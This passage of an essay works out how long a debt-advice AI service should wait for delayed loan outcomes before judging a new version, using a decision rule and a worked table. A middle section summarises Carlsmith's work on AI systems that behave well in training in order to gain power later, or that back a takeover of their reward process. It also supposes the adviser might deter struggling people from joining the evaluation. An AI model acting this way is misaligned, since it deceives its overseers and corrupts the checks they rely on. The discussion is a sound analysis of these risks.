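But training often keeps pushing in the same direction. If each update shifts normally distributed choices by the same amount, the exponent is the square of the number of updates. After twelve weeks the figure is 1.02¹⁴⁴, or about 17, so 100,000 outcomes are worth about 5,800. After a year they are worth practically nothing. The late outcomes would probably be more useful for training the predictor than the adviser. If a person with certain debts took a certain loan and fell into arrears, that is still informative, whichever version of the adviser recommended the loan and however it worded the recommendation.

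Revising rewards is also tempting because it could teach a system to plan further ahead without slowing its training, but some researchers see a danger in that. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks whether AI systems might behave well in training only so that they can gain power later. A system would do this only if it cared about something beyond the episode, so it matters how training on distant results affects its goals.

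Carlsmith thinks that training a system to maximise a company's yearly profit through many year-long episodes would fail because "there isn't enough time". Where long episodes are possible, he thinks training puts no direct pressure on the system to care about anything after the last consequence that affects its reward. Training that rewards results over a month penalises a system for ignoring those results, and also for sacrificing them to a more distant aim. He still suspects that longer episodes make such distant aims somewhat more likely, because the system gets used to reasoning about the distant future. He calls part of this intuition "very hazy" and offers no experiment to support it.

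He is more worried about rewarding short-term behaviour based on an assessor's guess about its long-term results. The system may learn only to please the assessor. If it instead learns to pursue long-term results, the assessor may be unable to tell which ones. For example, a plan might look likely to make a company successful in three years but also do a lot of damage to other people, and only a reward based on what happened three years later could reflect that damage.

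By this reasoning, revising the reward makes a guess safer because real consequences correct it up to the date of the last revision. It also gives the system a stake in everything that could affect its reward until then. Carlsmith notes that a system seeking reward within a month would have reason to support any takeover of the reward process that increased its reward within that month. A debt adviser's training succeeds only if the adviser is sensitive to what happens by month twelve. The risk for this service is more modest. For example, the adviser might discourage people in trouble from taking part in the check, which is another reason to take arrears from creditors' records.

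### A rule for choosing the wait

Waiting is worthwhile when the value of correcting a decision exceeds the cost of making it later. The service should wait if

P × G × people served after the wait > E × people served during the wait

where P is the chance that the late result would reverse the decision, G is the gain per person from reversing it, and E is the expected gain per person from acting now.

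Suppose a new version of the debt adviser has improved on-time payment in month one. Of versions that do this, three in four lower arrears by 2 percentage points, and one in four raises them by 4 points, as the new loan might. Launching immediately has an expected gain of

E = 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5 points

Waiting another eleven months for the full check would stop the harmful versions. In that case P is 0.25 and G is 4 points, so the correction is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 point for each person served afterwards. One month's volunteers, split equally, would be enough for the test, because the good and bad versions differ by 6 points and the standard error is about 1 point.

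The correction gains twice as much per person as the delay loses, so the service has to use the answer for at least half as long as it waited for it. After an 11-month wait, that means using it for at least 5.5 months, until 16.5 months after the month-one result. The number of volunteers joining each month affects the gain and the loss equally, so a larger service should wait just as long as a smaller one, unless its size gives it clearer evidence sooner.

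The service could also decide at month six. If missed payments had exposed four in five of the harmful versions by then, the expected gain from launching would be 1.3 points. The table shows how many people each choice would keep out of arrears on average, assuming 100,000 volunteers a year.

| How long the decision lasts after the month-one result | Decide at month one | Decide at month six | Decide at month twelve |
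|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 250 | 108 | 0 |
| 12 months | 500 | 758 | 125 |
| 36 months | 1,500 | 3,358 | 3,125 |
| 60 months | 2,500 | 5,958 | 6,125 |

Deciding at month one is best if the decision will last less than about eight months, at month six if it will last between eight and 50 months, and at month twelve if it will last longer. A service that replaced its adviser as often as OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's models would never wait for the twelve-month check to judge a whole version.

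Decisions made at Netflix after two weeks matched those made after two months about 95% of the time. If reversing a wrong decision gained as much per user as acting on the early result did, waiting the extra seven weeks would be worthwhile only for decisions that lasted almost three years or more. Platforms that rarely wait may be acting sensibly, at least when they choose among changes that people designed.

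The table assumes that a launch is final. If the service can launch at month one, keep a holdout, and withdraw a bad version at month twelve, it gets the early gain and can still correct a mistake. For a decision lasting 36 months, this would keep out about 3,580 people instead of 3,125, ignoring the small loss from the holdout. The service should then wait only if E is negative, which in this example happens when more than a third of promising versions are harmful.

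However, withdrawing the version wouldn't undo the harm to people who had already taken the loan, and there is a one in four chance that about 3,700 more people would have fallen into arrears by month twelve. If the service gives more than 1.5 times as much weight to putting one person into arrears as to keeping one out, it should wait even though E is positive. Withdrawal is also harder if the service has trained eleven monthly versions on top of the bad one, because it then has to discard them or find out which inherited the fault.

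The length of time in the rule is how long the decision will stay in effect, which can be much longer than the model is in use. The wording of a payment reminder may last only until the next release, so the service can choose it based on first-month payments. The twelve-month check is better used for decisions that last longer, such as the choice between strict and lenient plans.
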